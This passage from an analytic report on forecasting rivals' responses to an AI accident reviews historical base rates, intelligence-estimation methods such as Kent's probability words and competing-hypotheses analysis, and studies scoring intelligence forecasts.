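| Seven famous shocks | Any binding agreement within two years | 2 | 33% |
| Seven famous shocks | Binding limits on the activity within two years | 1 | 22% |
| All thirteen | Any binding agreement within two years | 2 | 20% |
| All thirteen | Binding limits on the activity within two years | 1 | 13% |

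So changing which cases are counted alone lowers the answer from 44% to 13%. Either figure is of little use to a reader unless the forecaster explains how the cases were chosen.

The type of shock may also matter. Hiroshima and Sputnik showed what a rival could do, and both led to races. The Soviet Union set up a special committee to speed up its own bomb less than a month after Hiroshima. Two cases can't prove a pattern, but they match how AI developers responded to ChatGPT and Gemini 3.

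### Is AI too different?

Larger studies avoid some of the problems with hand-picked cases, though they mostly cover natural disasters. *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry* (Lee, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) studied rival states from 1900 to 2010 and found that sudden disasters shortened the time until their next military dispute. Its explanation is that leaders who handle a disaster badly look for a foreign quarrel to distract the public, especially when they face unrest at home and have several rivals. A government embarrassed by an AI accident might have the same motive to blame a foreign country.

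*Avalanches and Olive Branches* (Akcinaroglu, DiCicco and Radziszewski, 2011) offers more hopeful evidence from earthquakes in two long rivalries. It found that public sympathy after a disaster can make hostility politically damaging for leaders, but that routine violence between communities discourages that sympathy. This helps to explain why Greece and Turkey fared differently from India and Pakistan. The two studies are compatible, since disasters could increase conflict on average and still bring some rivals together.

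The objection that AI is unlike anything on the list is harder to answer. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but nobody has a substitute for advanced AI, and governments want it for their armies. Countries can measure the fallout from a rival's nuclear tests, while a training run is hard to detect from outside. AI also changes faster than governments can negotiate treaties, so an agreement reached after 28 months would cover models that nobody used any more.

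Critics discussed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) argue that the world has no consensus on the risks of AI, unlike the unified response to Hiroshima. This overstates how unified that response was. The American plan to put atomic energy under international control failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, so any agreement about the danger did little to produce cooperation.

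These differences are reasons to adjust the estimate away from the base rate in the last step of the method, and most of them lower it. The institutions have also weakened. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes how governments launched AI safety institutes after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, but within two years the British and American institutes had been renamed and the summits had dropped "safety" for "AI Action". Someone who thinks AI is too different for the past to be any guide still needs an estimate, and will probably base it on whichever disaster they remember best.

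One pattern from reactors and earthquakes also applies to AI. The research website Disaster Diplomacy, which draws on the work of Ilan Kelman, concludes that disasters can speed up diplomacy that already has some other basis but do not create it. The test ban talks, the IAEA's guidelines and the plans for an ozone conference all existed before the shocks that made them famous, and the US-China incident channel came out of a summit that was already scheduled. The US and China have announced no talks on limiting AI training. A reasonable adjustment from the table's 20% and 13% might therefore be up to about 25% for a binding agreement on reporting AI accidents within two years of a serious one, and down to about 5% for a binding limit on training.

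## How do intelligence agencies judge what a rival intends?

Past disasters give a rough idea of how often governments cooperate after a shock, but an intelligence agency has to predict what one particular rival will do. It assesses the rival's capabilities and intentions separately, and intentions are much harder to judge.

Sherman Kent ran the CIA office that wrote the US government's national estimates. His *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes an imaginary officer explaining spy photographs of a foreign airfield. The officer first gives the length of the runway, which anyone can measure from the photographs. He then says that the airfield is almost certainly military, because all the aircraft on it are military. Last, he says that the owners will probably lengthen the runway. No photograph could confirm that, because the owners "may not yet have made up their minds".

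Rivals can also hide their intentions more easily than their hardware. A large stock of AI chips fills buildings and draws power, but only a few people may know about a decision to stop using them. Intentions can change faster too. OpenAI decided on its broad pause in September 2026 within hours of a disclosure, and no company can double its computing power that quickly.

Spying helps least in the case Kent described, where the rival has not yet decided. A foreign agency that had stolen President Reagan's diary a few days before he chose to back a strong ozone treaty would have learned only that he was undecided.

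Analysts usually start with capability because it shows which actions a rival cannot take. A lab without enough chips cannot race, whatever it wants. But the strongest rivals, which matter most, have the most options, so analysts can infer the least about their intentions from capability.

### What "a serious possibility" meant

An estimate is a formal intelligence judgement about something uncertain in the present or future. Kent's office drafted each National Intelligence Estimate from the agencies' written contributions. About twenty specialists argued over the draft, a board reviewed it, and the heads of the agencies approved the final text.

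In March 1951 this process produced an estimate that an attack that year on Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Stalin, "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a senior State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all agreed to the same sentence, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

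A 1951 US National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility", and the board members who had agreed on that wording meant anything from 20% to 80% by it. The attack never came, so a 20% forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.04 and an 80% forecast 0.64, where lower is better. The estimate itself can't be scored because it didn't give a probability.

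Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a table that matched five phrases to five ranges of odds. They also proposed using "possible" without an adjective, and only for things whose odds nobody could estimate. The US agencies now have a similar scale with seven steps. It is set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

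| Phrase | Kent's range | Today's US range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | Not used | 80–95% |
| Probable, likely | 63–87% | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | 45–55% |
| Probably not, unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Not used | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not, almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% |

Kent's colleagues were slow to adopt his table. He called his opponents the "poets". One of them argued that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision, and the group also said that many readers would ignore the definitions. A survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, supported their point about readers. It found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other words. Kent gave up on an official vocabulary, and the agencies adopted one only decades later.

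Even the official scale is coarse. The earlier estimate of a 25% chance that governments agree to report AI accidents to one another would be labeled "unlikely", and so would a 44% chance. An analyst may call both a 6% and a 19% chance "very unlikely", though the difference would matter a great deal to a lab wondering whether rivals would follow its pause.

The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Suppose an analyst gives Beijing a 50% chance of using the new incident channel after an accident. She may have several good sources who report that officials are evenly split, or know nothing. The likelihood is the same in both cases, but she should be more confident in the first. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers confuse them. It also requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives to their main judgement and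 to name the signs that would change their minds.

A commentator in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, wrote that analysts were "quite unlikely" to use the scale. The phrase is not one of the scale's terms, and the commentator defined it as less than 30% of the time.

### Indicators and warning

Some analysts watch for a rival's preparations rather than guess at its thinking. Cynthia Grabo, who spent much of the Cold War looking for signs of a Soviet attack, wrote a manual on the method in the early 1970s. The US government kept it classified for decades and published a shortened version, *Anticipating Surprise*, in 2002.

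Analysts begin in quiet times by listing what a rival would have to do before attacking, such as calling up reservists or moving fuel and field hospitals towards the border. They learn what normal activity looks like and watch for departures from it. One sign means little, because armies also move fuel for exercises. Several unusual signs at once mean more, particularly if they involve expensive steps that a government would not bother to take if it were bluffing. Grabo insisted that warning was a judgement that somebody had to reach and pass on to leaders in time, not just a collection of reports.

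A sign is a useful indicator only if it is more common when the rival intends one course of action than when it intends another. Rising chip orders are not a useful indicator of racing, because a lab carrying on as planned also buys more chips.

The method suits armies better than AI labs because mobilisation takes weeks and is visible by satellite. A lab can stop a training run in minutes, so the first sign of a pause may be a late announcement, as it was with Anthropic's pause in August 2026. Racing gives more warning if it requires new data centres, but not if the lab brings forward a nearly finished model.

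Rivals can also fake indicators, which works best with signs that take little effort to produce, such as speeches and leaks. Individuals deceive agencies too. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) gives the example of Curveball, an informant who falsely claimed to have worked on Iraq's biological weapons. His story became part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. The Iraqi government denied having such weapons and had no part in his lie.

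### Thinking like the rival

Analysts can also deceive themselves by mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival shares their values and way of reasoning. An American analyst who fears losing control of AI may assume that a frightening accident would push Beijing towards a slowdown, because it would make her want one.

China's commerce ministry may have made the same kind of mistake in September 2026, when it treated Amodei's essay as evidence of Washington's aims. The head of a leading Chinese company would be unlikely to publish a plan for national policy without official approval, so an official in Beijing might assume that Amodei had approval too. The ministry may instead have known that this was a misreading and found it useful.

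In leadership analysis, analysts study a leader's career, speeches, health and past decisions to try to predict how that person will behave under pressure, relying on these facts instead of their own assumptions. In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote a profile of Hitler for America's wartime intelligence service and judged suicide to be his most plausible end. The CIA prepared profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat for President Carter before the Camp David peace talks in 1978. Successes like Langer's are easy to remember, though, and agencies seldom publish their wrong predictions.

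Profiles might work fairly well for AI companies, several of which have founders who give long interviews about their beliefs. They would work less well if someone else made the decision. For example, an analyst with a perfect profile of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would still not know what the State Council would let him do.

A red team is a group whose job is to think as the rival would, or to attack the agency's main conclusion. The CIA set up a permanent one, the Red Cell, just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A red team can still mirror-image. If none of its members has worked in a Chinese ministry, they may reason as Americans would in a Chinese official's position.

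Mixing viewpoints within a team may reduce bias. In *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008), nine teams of three students analysed a case, and bias was stronger in teams whose members started with similar beliefs than in mixed teams. But the sample was small, and the students were not forecasting what a foreign government would do.

### A matrix for competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, is the best-known of the agencies' structured techniques. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set it out in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He worried about confirmation bias, the habit of settling on one explanation and then collecting evidence for it, so analysts using ACH test every explanation against every piece of evidence.

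The method has eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses.
2. List the evidence.
3. Put the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, and rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well.
5. Add up the evidence against each hypothesis, and prefer the hypothesis with the least against it.
6. Check whether the result depends on one or two doubtful items.
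7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the winner.
8. Name the signs that would change the conclusion.

Suppose a serious AI accident happened six months ago and analysts want to know how a Chinese lab is responding. It may be racing, quietly slowing down or seeking an agreement with its rivals. To keep the table small, racing here includes continuing at full speed. The lab and all the evidence are invented.

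| Evidence | Races | Slows quietly | Seeks an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive says that safety comes first | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| China's foreign ministry attacks American calls to slow down | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The lab keeps hiring engineers | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Its safety staff go to a yearly meeting with American researchers | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
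| Its next model is three months late | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Score (one point off for each inconsistency) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Only the late model helps the analyst choose between the hypotheses. Chief executives praise safety whatever they are doing. The foreign ministry's attack is weak evidence of racing, because the ministry was just as hostile shortly before China agreed to the incident channel. The meeting is weak evidence of cooperation, because the same staff went last year. The late model would be surprising if the lab were racing, and also if it wanted an agreement, assuming it would rather have a strong new model on sale before negotiating.

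ACH is most useful for identifying evidence that doesn't help answer the question, such as the first four items, which an analyst could otherwise have used to fill a briefing.

### The same evidence in odds

By the rules of ACH, the quiet slowdown wins, since nothing counts against it. But the matrix has no place for how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence arrived. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, does:

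new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

As an illustration, suppose the analyst first gave racing an 80% chance, a quiet slowdown 10% and an agreement 10%. She thinks the model would be late 60% of the time if the lab had paused some training, and 20% of the time if it had not. A late model is therefore three times as likely under a pause, so the odds of a slowdown rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a 25% chance. Racing falls to about 67% and an agreement to about 8%. The quiet slowdown came out ahead in the matrix, but it is still much less likely than racing.

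The result depends heavily on the 20% chance that a lab would be late without a pause. Chinese labs are short of advanced chips, and models run late for many reasons besides caution. If a lab that had not paused would be late half the time, a late model would be only 1.2 times as likely with a pause as without one, and the probability of a pause would rise from 10% to just 12%.

Analysts can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose two newspapers report the delay, both relying on the same anonymous employee. An analyst who multiplies by three for each story gets odds of 9 to 9, or 50%, from a single source. ACH does not prevent this mistake. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment they ran with Irwin in which people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. Making the overlap more obvious made the mistake worse.

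Deception also affects this ratio. A racing lab might leak a false story about delays to make its rivals relax. That possibility makes the story more likely if the lab is racing, so the analyst should change her estimate less, even without proof that the lab is lying.

### Does the matrix make analysts more accurate?

Controlled tests of ACH are much less encouraging than Heuer's description of it as "a surprisingly effective, proven process" in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter of his book that explains it. American and British official handbooks recommend the method.

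In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or to work however they liked. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and had statistics on 12 traits, such as which language its members spoke. Combining these with Bayes' rule gave correct probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes.

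The ACH group missed those answers by an average of 26 percentage points and the control group by 21, a difference that could easily have been chance. Both groups gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% with ACH and 154% without. The ACH group was much better at telling useful clues from useless ones, but this did not lead to better answers. Its ratings of the clues had a correlation of 0.68 with their real value, against 0.17 for the control group.

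The analysts' written notes help explain why. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, found that only three of the 25 ACH users took account of the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the 25 others. These base rates were the most valuable information in the exercise. Somebody who ignored all 12 clues and repeated the population shares would have been off by an average of 9.5 points, less than half the error of either group.

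Only five of the 25 ACH users followed the rule of counting evidence against a hypothesis and ignoring evidence for it. The other 20 may have been wise not to. Mandel and colleagues point out that under this rule, a hypothesis with four strong pieces of evidence for it and one strong piece against it loses to a hypothesis with almost no evidence either way.

Other tests have used messier evidence. Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases about graffiti suspects who might be gang members. Each case included words such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. Participants who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reasoned no more consistently than the control group on any of several measures, though the experiment did not measure accuracy. Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment by Martha Whitesmith, who found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias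 or the effect of the order in which evidence arrived.

Some results favour analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, found in 2000 that it had significant advantages over less formal approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). Lehner and Adelman, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, describe an early test with only 24 participants. ACH users showed less confirmation bias if they had no experience of analysis, but not if they were experienced. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce of the RAND Corporation reviewed a small sample of intelligence reports. Reports that used structured techniques tended to consider a wider range of outcomes, but the review did not show whether they were right more often.

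Defenders of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) reply that it almost certainly does no harm and probably does some good. They also say that these exercises are nothing like intelligence work, where analysts aren't given a list of tribes with percentages. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method that fails on a well-defined problem is unlikely to succeed on an ambiguous one.

That answer is premature because the exercise supplied all four hypotheses and therefore could not test whether ACH stops analysts from overlooking one. In the example of the Chinese lab, an analyst who had never thought of a quiet slowdown would read the late model as a technical failure. A blank column in the ACH matrix might have prompted her to look for another explanation. None of these experiments shows that ACH has this benefit, but they were not designed to test for it.

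Defenders of structured methods also value the written record. According to the National Academies, these methods are meant to improve teamwork and document the reasoning behind a judgement. In the British experiment, though, nine of the 25 ACH users reached final conclusions that did not match their own matrices, so a supervisor reading those matrices would have misunderstood how the analysts reached their answers.

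Mandel and colleagues got better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging the answers of all 50 analysts. The average error fell from 23 points to 9, a cut of 61%. Part of that gain came from the way averaging pulls extreme guesses towards the middle, and an answer of 25% for every tribe would have been off by only 13.5 points. The averaged answers were still more accurate than that, so the analysts knew something about the captured man that was hard to see in their individual answers.

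### What leaders look at instead

Leaders may not rely on their intelligence agencies' estimates at all. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and agencies judged a rival's intentions in three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the United States facing the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and then Reagan. She found that leaders paid most attention to what fitted their existing beliefs and to vivid personal experience, especially private meetings with the other side's leader. Agencies inferred intentions mainly from the rival's military forces, which they had the staff and equipment to count.

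Neither leaders' personal impressions nor intelligence agencies' focus on weapons is a reliable guide to a rival's intentions. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev persuaded him that Soviet aims had changed, while American intelligence kept pointing out that the Soviet arsenal had changed much less. Reagan was closer to the truth. But Neville Chamberlain's meetings with Hitler in September 1938 wrongly persuaded him that Hitler would keep his word. These few cases cannot show how often each approach misleads, and all of them predate the internet and AI.

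If the pattern holds, American agencies will judge China's AI plans largely by counting chips and data centres, and Trump will judge them largely by his meetings with Xi. They could reach opposite conclusions even from the same files. Hal Ford observed in a monograph on intelligence estimates that some had been accurate but ignored (Ford, in *Estimative Intelligence*).

American intelligence staff may also be growing less willing to disagree. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argued in July that firings and withdrawn security clearances were teaching them to keep quiet. Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026) reported that by November the CIA was reluctant to lend analysts to the National Intelligence Council, which now writes the national estimates. To estimate how Beijing would respond to an AI accident, the council would need experts on China and experts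 on AI, and it would have to borrow many of them.

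## How accurate are intelligence forecasts when they are scored?

The experiments on competing hypotheses tested analysts on invented tribes and graffiti suspects, but a few researchers have scored the forecasts that agencies write for their governments. The best results come from one small Canadian unit, which did far better than earlier research on political experts would suggest, while American reports did worse than the Canadian ones.

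### A Canadian unit keeps score

Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat writes about foreign affairs for the Privy Council Office and other senior officials. Analysts in its Middle East and Africa division gave the forecasts in their drafts a probability out of ten, but left the numbers out of the finished reports. David Mandel, the psychologist who later scored the forecasts, recalled in the magazine Policy Options that analysts used the numbers to remind themselves what words such as "likely" were supposed to mean. His co-author, Alan Barnes, was already recording how the forecast events turned out.

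Mandel and Barnes (2014) found 3,881 judgments in the division's reports from March 2005 to December 2011 for *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. About 60% were plain forecasts, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. They dropped forecasts with no number or no clear outcome, along with a few others, which left 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts. Experts from outside the division judged the outcomes.

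The average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for someone who knew the base rate and repeated it every time. Discrimination was also excellent, since the analysts would have given an event that happened a higher probability than one that did not about 94% of the time. The average Brier score stayed below 0.1 when Mandel and Barnes added back ambiguous or vaguely worded forecasts.

Calibration was good too, although the probabilities were off by about 13 percentage points on average. Most of that error came from underconfidence, meaning the analysts' probabilities were too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes found that changing every 75% to 90% and every 90% to 100%, with matching changes at the low end, would have cut the average error to under five points. They chose that correction after seeing the outcomes, so it would probably work less well on new forecasts.

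Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones (95% against 91% on the same measure), and analysts did better on easier forecasts than on harder ones (97% against 91%). They were more underconfident on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more to policy, whereas people in laboratory studies usually become overconfident when questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes suggest, without having tested it, that analysts hedge because they have to defend their work to sceptical managers and ministers. This explanation seems plausible.

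### Were the questions easy?

Philip Tetlock had spent years scoring political experts and found them overconfident. His best forecasters explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts. In reply, *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) pointed out that 59% of the Canadian forecasts ran for less than six months and 96% for less than a year. Many of Tetlock's had run for five years or more.

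More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0.01 or better, where 0.01 is the score a 10% forecast gets when the event does not happen. The rest must then have averaged 0.14 or worse, which is respectable but much less remarkable.

Tetlock and Mellers also objected that experts had rated each question's difficulty in hindsight. Suppose an analyst must forecast whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If the date passes without one, the question looks easy, although a single junior officer opening fire could have changed the answer.

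Mandel and Barnes studied a larger set of 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017). They could score 2,013 of them after translating the analysts' words into numbers, and again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence. The most certain forecasts discriminated worse than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if easy questions explained the results. The key judgments, which the reports present as most authoritative, were as accurate as the rest.

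This only partly answers the objection. An analyst's certainty reflects how easy a question seemed to her, and all the questions could still be easier than forecasting a crisis. The unit may also be unusual, since few agencies ask analysts for numerical forecasts and then check their accuracy.

The other 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the total, were too vague to score. Mandel and Barnes showed that even if each of these counted as a 50% guess, the analysts would overall have done much better than guessing. But a minister would have learned little from the vague forecasts.

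### American reports and an internal market

American intelligence estimates rarely contain numerical probabilities, so Lehner, Michelson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, developed a way to score forecasts without them. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), they extracted each predicted event from a document and asked several readers what probability the text implied. Other people, who had not seen the forecast, then judged whether the event had happened. The team tried this on 14 documents, including two declassified National Intelligence Estimates and nine forecasts by the private company Stratfor.

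The method produced 187 scorable events. The implied probabilities missed the outcomes by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.5 for always answering 50%. Calibration was better, with an average gap of 11 points between the implied probabilities and how often the events happened. The 2007 estimate on Iraq's stability did little better than chance. Readers interpreted it as giving 62% to the events that happened and 58% to those that did not, though this is based on only 26 events.

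Several forecasts in that estimate concerned other countries' behaviour. The judges agreed that Syria had done what the estimate predicted, sheltering Iraqi Baathists and doing too little to keep foreign jihadists out of Iraq. Two other forecasts were harder to score. Readers took the text to mean an 83% chance that outside actors would not be a major driver of violence in Iraq. One judge decided that they had been and the other could not say, so the forecast counted as a miss. Three readers interpreted the estimate as giving a 70%, 50% and 30% chance, respectively, that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, and the judges disagreed about whether it had.

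The US agencies also ran a prediction market on a classified network, where analysts traded points instead of money. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared this market with 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports on the same questions. Five experienced analysts read the reports and wrote down the probabilities the reports implied. The market's average error was 0.30, and the reports' was 0.42.

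The market's fresher news does not seem to explain its lead, even though its questions opened at least 13 days after the reports came out. When the readers took later events into account, the reports' error fell only to 0.39, and the market's advantage was smallest where the delay was longest.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, found a more serious problem. The five readers had made their own forecasts before reading each report. These were about as accurate as the market's (both had an average Brier score of 0.19), and they correlated strongly with the probabilities the readers assigned to the reports' forecasts. A reader who expected a coup may have read an ambiguous paragraph as forecasting one. If so, Stastny and Lehner were partly measuring the readers' own opinions, with some error added by interpreting the reports.

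Mandel proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, which would be a much fairer test. Until someone runs that test, the existing comparison is weak evidence that the market is better.

Both the reports and the market predicted too much change. Only eight of the 24 events that the reports put at around 70% happened, and only four of the 15 that the market put at around 70% did. Overall, 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who knew that rate in advance and forecast 18% for every event would have had a Brier score of about 0.15. With each question counted once and each published probability band taken at its midpoint, the market scored roughly 0.14, barely better than that, and the reports scored roughly 0.22, which is worse.

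The reports were still of some use, seemingly because they contained good evidence against their own forecasts. On 37 occasions a reader moved away from a report's conclusion after reading it, and 32 of those moves made the reader more accurate.

### What the volunteers managed

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began sponsoring a forecasting tournament in 2011. Five research groups recruited their own forecasters to answer IARPA's questions. After two years, the Good Judgment Project, whose members included Tetlock and Mellers, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups.

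*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% sure of their answers and right 63.3% of the time. IARPA had tried to exclude questions with obvious answers by aiming for events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening, so easy questions are a less likely explanation here than in Canada.

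An hour of online training cut overconfidence from 4.3 points to 2.0 among people who worked alone, and trained people working in teams were overconfident by 0.7 points. Even so, forecasts the volunteers made with complete confidence came true only 84% of the time. Their self-rated expertise on a question made little difference.

Each year the project named its top 2% as superforecasters. They mostly stayed ahead the next year, instead of falling back as lucky people do. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, analysed data in which the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.093, against 0.153 for all the forecasters. According to a 2013 newspaper column cited by Tetlock and Mellers, the tournament's best methods had also beaten the intelligence agencies' own forecasts.

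### What vague words cost

Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from the project to test the argument between Kent and his "poets". If finer probabilities were false precision, rounding them would not make the forecasts less accurate. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

| Forecasts rounded to | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
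|---|---|---|
| The seven official US phrases | 0.7% | 6% |
| Three levels, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Two levels, as when a report says only "we judge" | 31% | 562% |

The huge percentage losses for superforecasters can mislead because their scores are often close to zero. If a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that does not happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding 2% to 17%, the middle of the lowest of three categories, raises the score to 0.028, which is 70 times worse but still very good. The median losses for superforecasters were much smaller, at 1.7%, 55% and 142%. Even so, rounding made forecasts less accurate on average, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

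Rounding forecasts to the official seven-phrase scale made them only slightly less accurate, but Friedman and colleagues' result assumes that readers know what each phrase means, and they often don't. In Stastny and Lehner's study, there were 83 questions on which at least two readers interpreted the same report, and on 22 of these their answers were 50 points or more apart. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of the Canadian research and found that forecasts were accurate but underconfident whether or not analysts had used numbers. However, the forecasts became substantially less accurate if readers relied on their own interpretation of the words. This is a stronger reason to print the numbers than the small loss of accuracy from rounding.

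### Nearly 2,000 officials take a test

The largest recent study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), reached the opposite conclusion from the Canadian ones. It collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges, who came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most of the questions concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and the others were forecasts.

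When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have scored better by assigning every statement a 50% chance. They could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence outweighed this ability.

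Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever a question suggested. He asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 such pairs, the two average answers added up to 110%. An official asked only "how likely is Beijing to race?" will probably overestimate the chance, and would give a better estimate if she had to divide 100% among racing, slowing down and the other possibilities.

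Overconfidence was worse on the forecasts than on the factual questions, though the forecasts may have been harder. Reading for two minutes about earlier groups' mistakes improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better), which is still worse than answering 50% to every question.

Friedman presents the survey results as evidence about intuition only, and answers given in a classroom are a poor guide to the accuracy of a report that analysts have argued over for weeks. The Canadian analysts had time, managers and a subject they specialized in. But the officials in Friedman's sample resemble the people who read intelligence reports and act on them, often in a hurry.

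### Why agencies rarely keep score

To measure its accuracy, an agency needs numerical forecasts and a record of what happened next. Mandel and Barnes observed that most agencies have neither. Looking up the outcomes of old forecasts takes time away from new crises, and some people may be nervous about what the scores would show.

Some of the resistance to scoring is a matter of principle. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman reported in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the US intelligence agencies would rather have experts review the quality of an analysis than measure how often its forecasts were right. This preference has some merit, because sound reasoning can lead to a wrong forecast. But reviewers who know how events turned out find it hard to judge the reasoning fairly.

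Tetlock and Mellers describe political overseers who berate an agency for missing one event and then for a false alarm about another. The agency's easiest response is to avoid repeating its last mistake, so it becomes either quicker or slower to raise the alarm without getting better at telling real threats from false ones. Mellers told a National Academies workshop that without a numerical measure of accuracy, the agencies could not judge whether new tools and training worked.

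The tournament and the internal market did not change this much. According to *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022), the agencies struggled to build crowd forecasts into their reports between 2010 and 2020. In May 2026, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro were still arguing for doing so in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, and they carefully presented forecasting as an addition to existing methods, not a replacement.

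### Do the scores apply to a rival's response?

The public data don't show how many of the scored forecasts concerned an adversary's decision after a surprise. The online description of the Canadian data, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), lists the analyst's experience and each forecast's difficulty, importance, time frame, probability and outcome, but not the kind of event. Readers therefore can't distinguish a forecast that a king will stay on his throne from a forecast of how he will respond to an invasion.

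Two of the studies excluded conditional forecasts, which are the kind most like those AI developers need. About 15% of the Canadian judgments, or roughly 580, had the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", and Mandel and Barnes excluded them all. Lehner and colleagues also excluded such forecasts. The IARPA tournament did include 72 conditional questions. One was whether North Korea would successfully test a nuclear weapon by March 2014, first assuming that a UN committee added names to its sanctions list and then assuming that it did not. This is the right form of question, but adding names to a sanctions list is not much of a shock, and the volunteers' overall averages combine these questions with the rest.

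A good average can also hide a bad record on rare questions. Suppose 5% of the 1,514 Canadian forecasts had been about rivals' decisions after surprises, and the analysts had scored 0.25 on them, the same as if they had always answered 50%. An average of 0.065 on the rest would still have produced the published 0.074. Tetlock and Mellers make a similar point about analysts whose only error is about World War III. If an analyst had given that war a 1% chance and it had happened, the forecast would have added less than 0.001 to the unit's average.

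The short horizons matter less for AI than Tetlock and Mellers' criticism might suggest. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and AI developers responded to the shocks of 2026 within days or a few months. Surprises make these responses difficult to forecast, because a forecaster has to predict how a rival would behave in a situation that may never have arisen.

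Forecasts about nuclear weapons are the closest thing to a scored record on rivals' intentions. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgments in American estimates about which countries would seek the bomb. About 80% of the judgments that Miller could test were right. The estimates were poor in the late 1950s and much better in the 1960s, apparently because the agencies learned from their early failures. By another scholar's count, published in Good Authority, British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European ones were wrong half the time.

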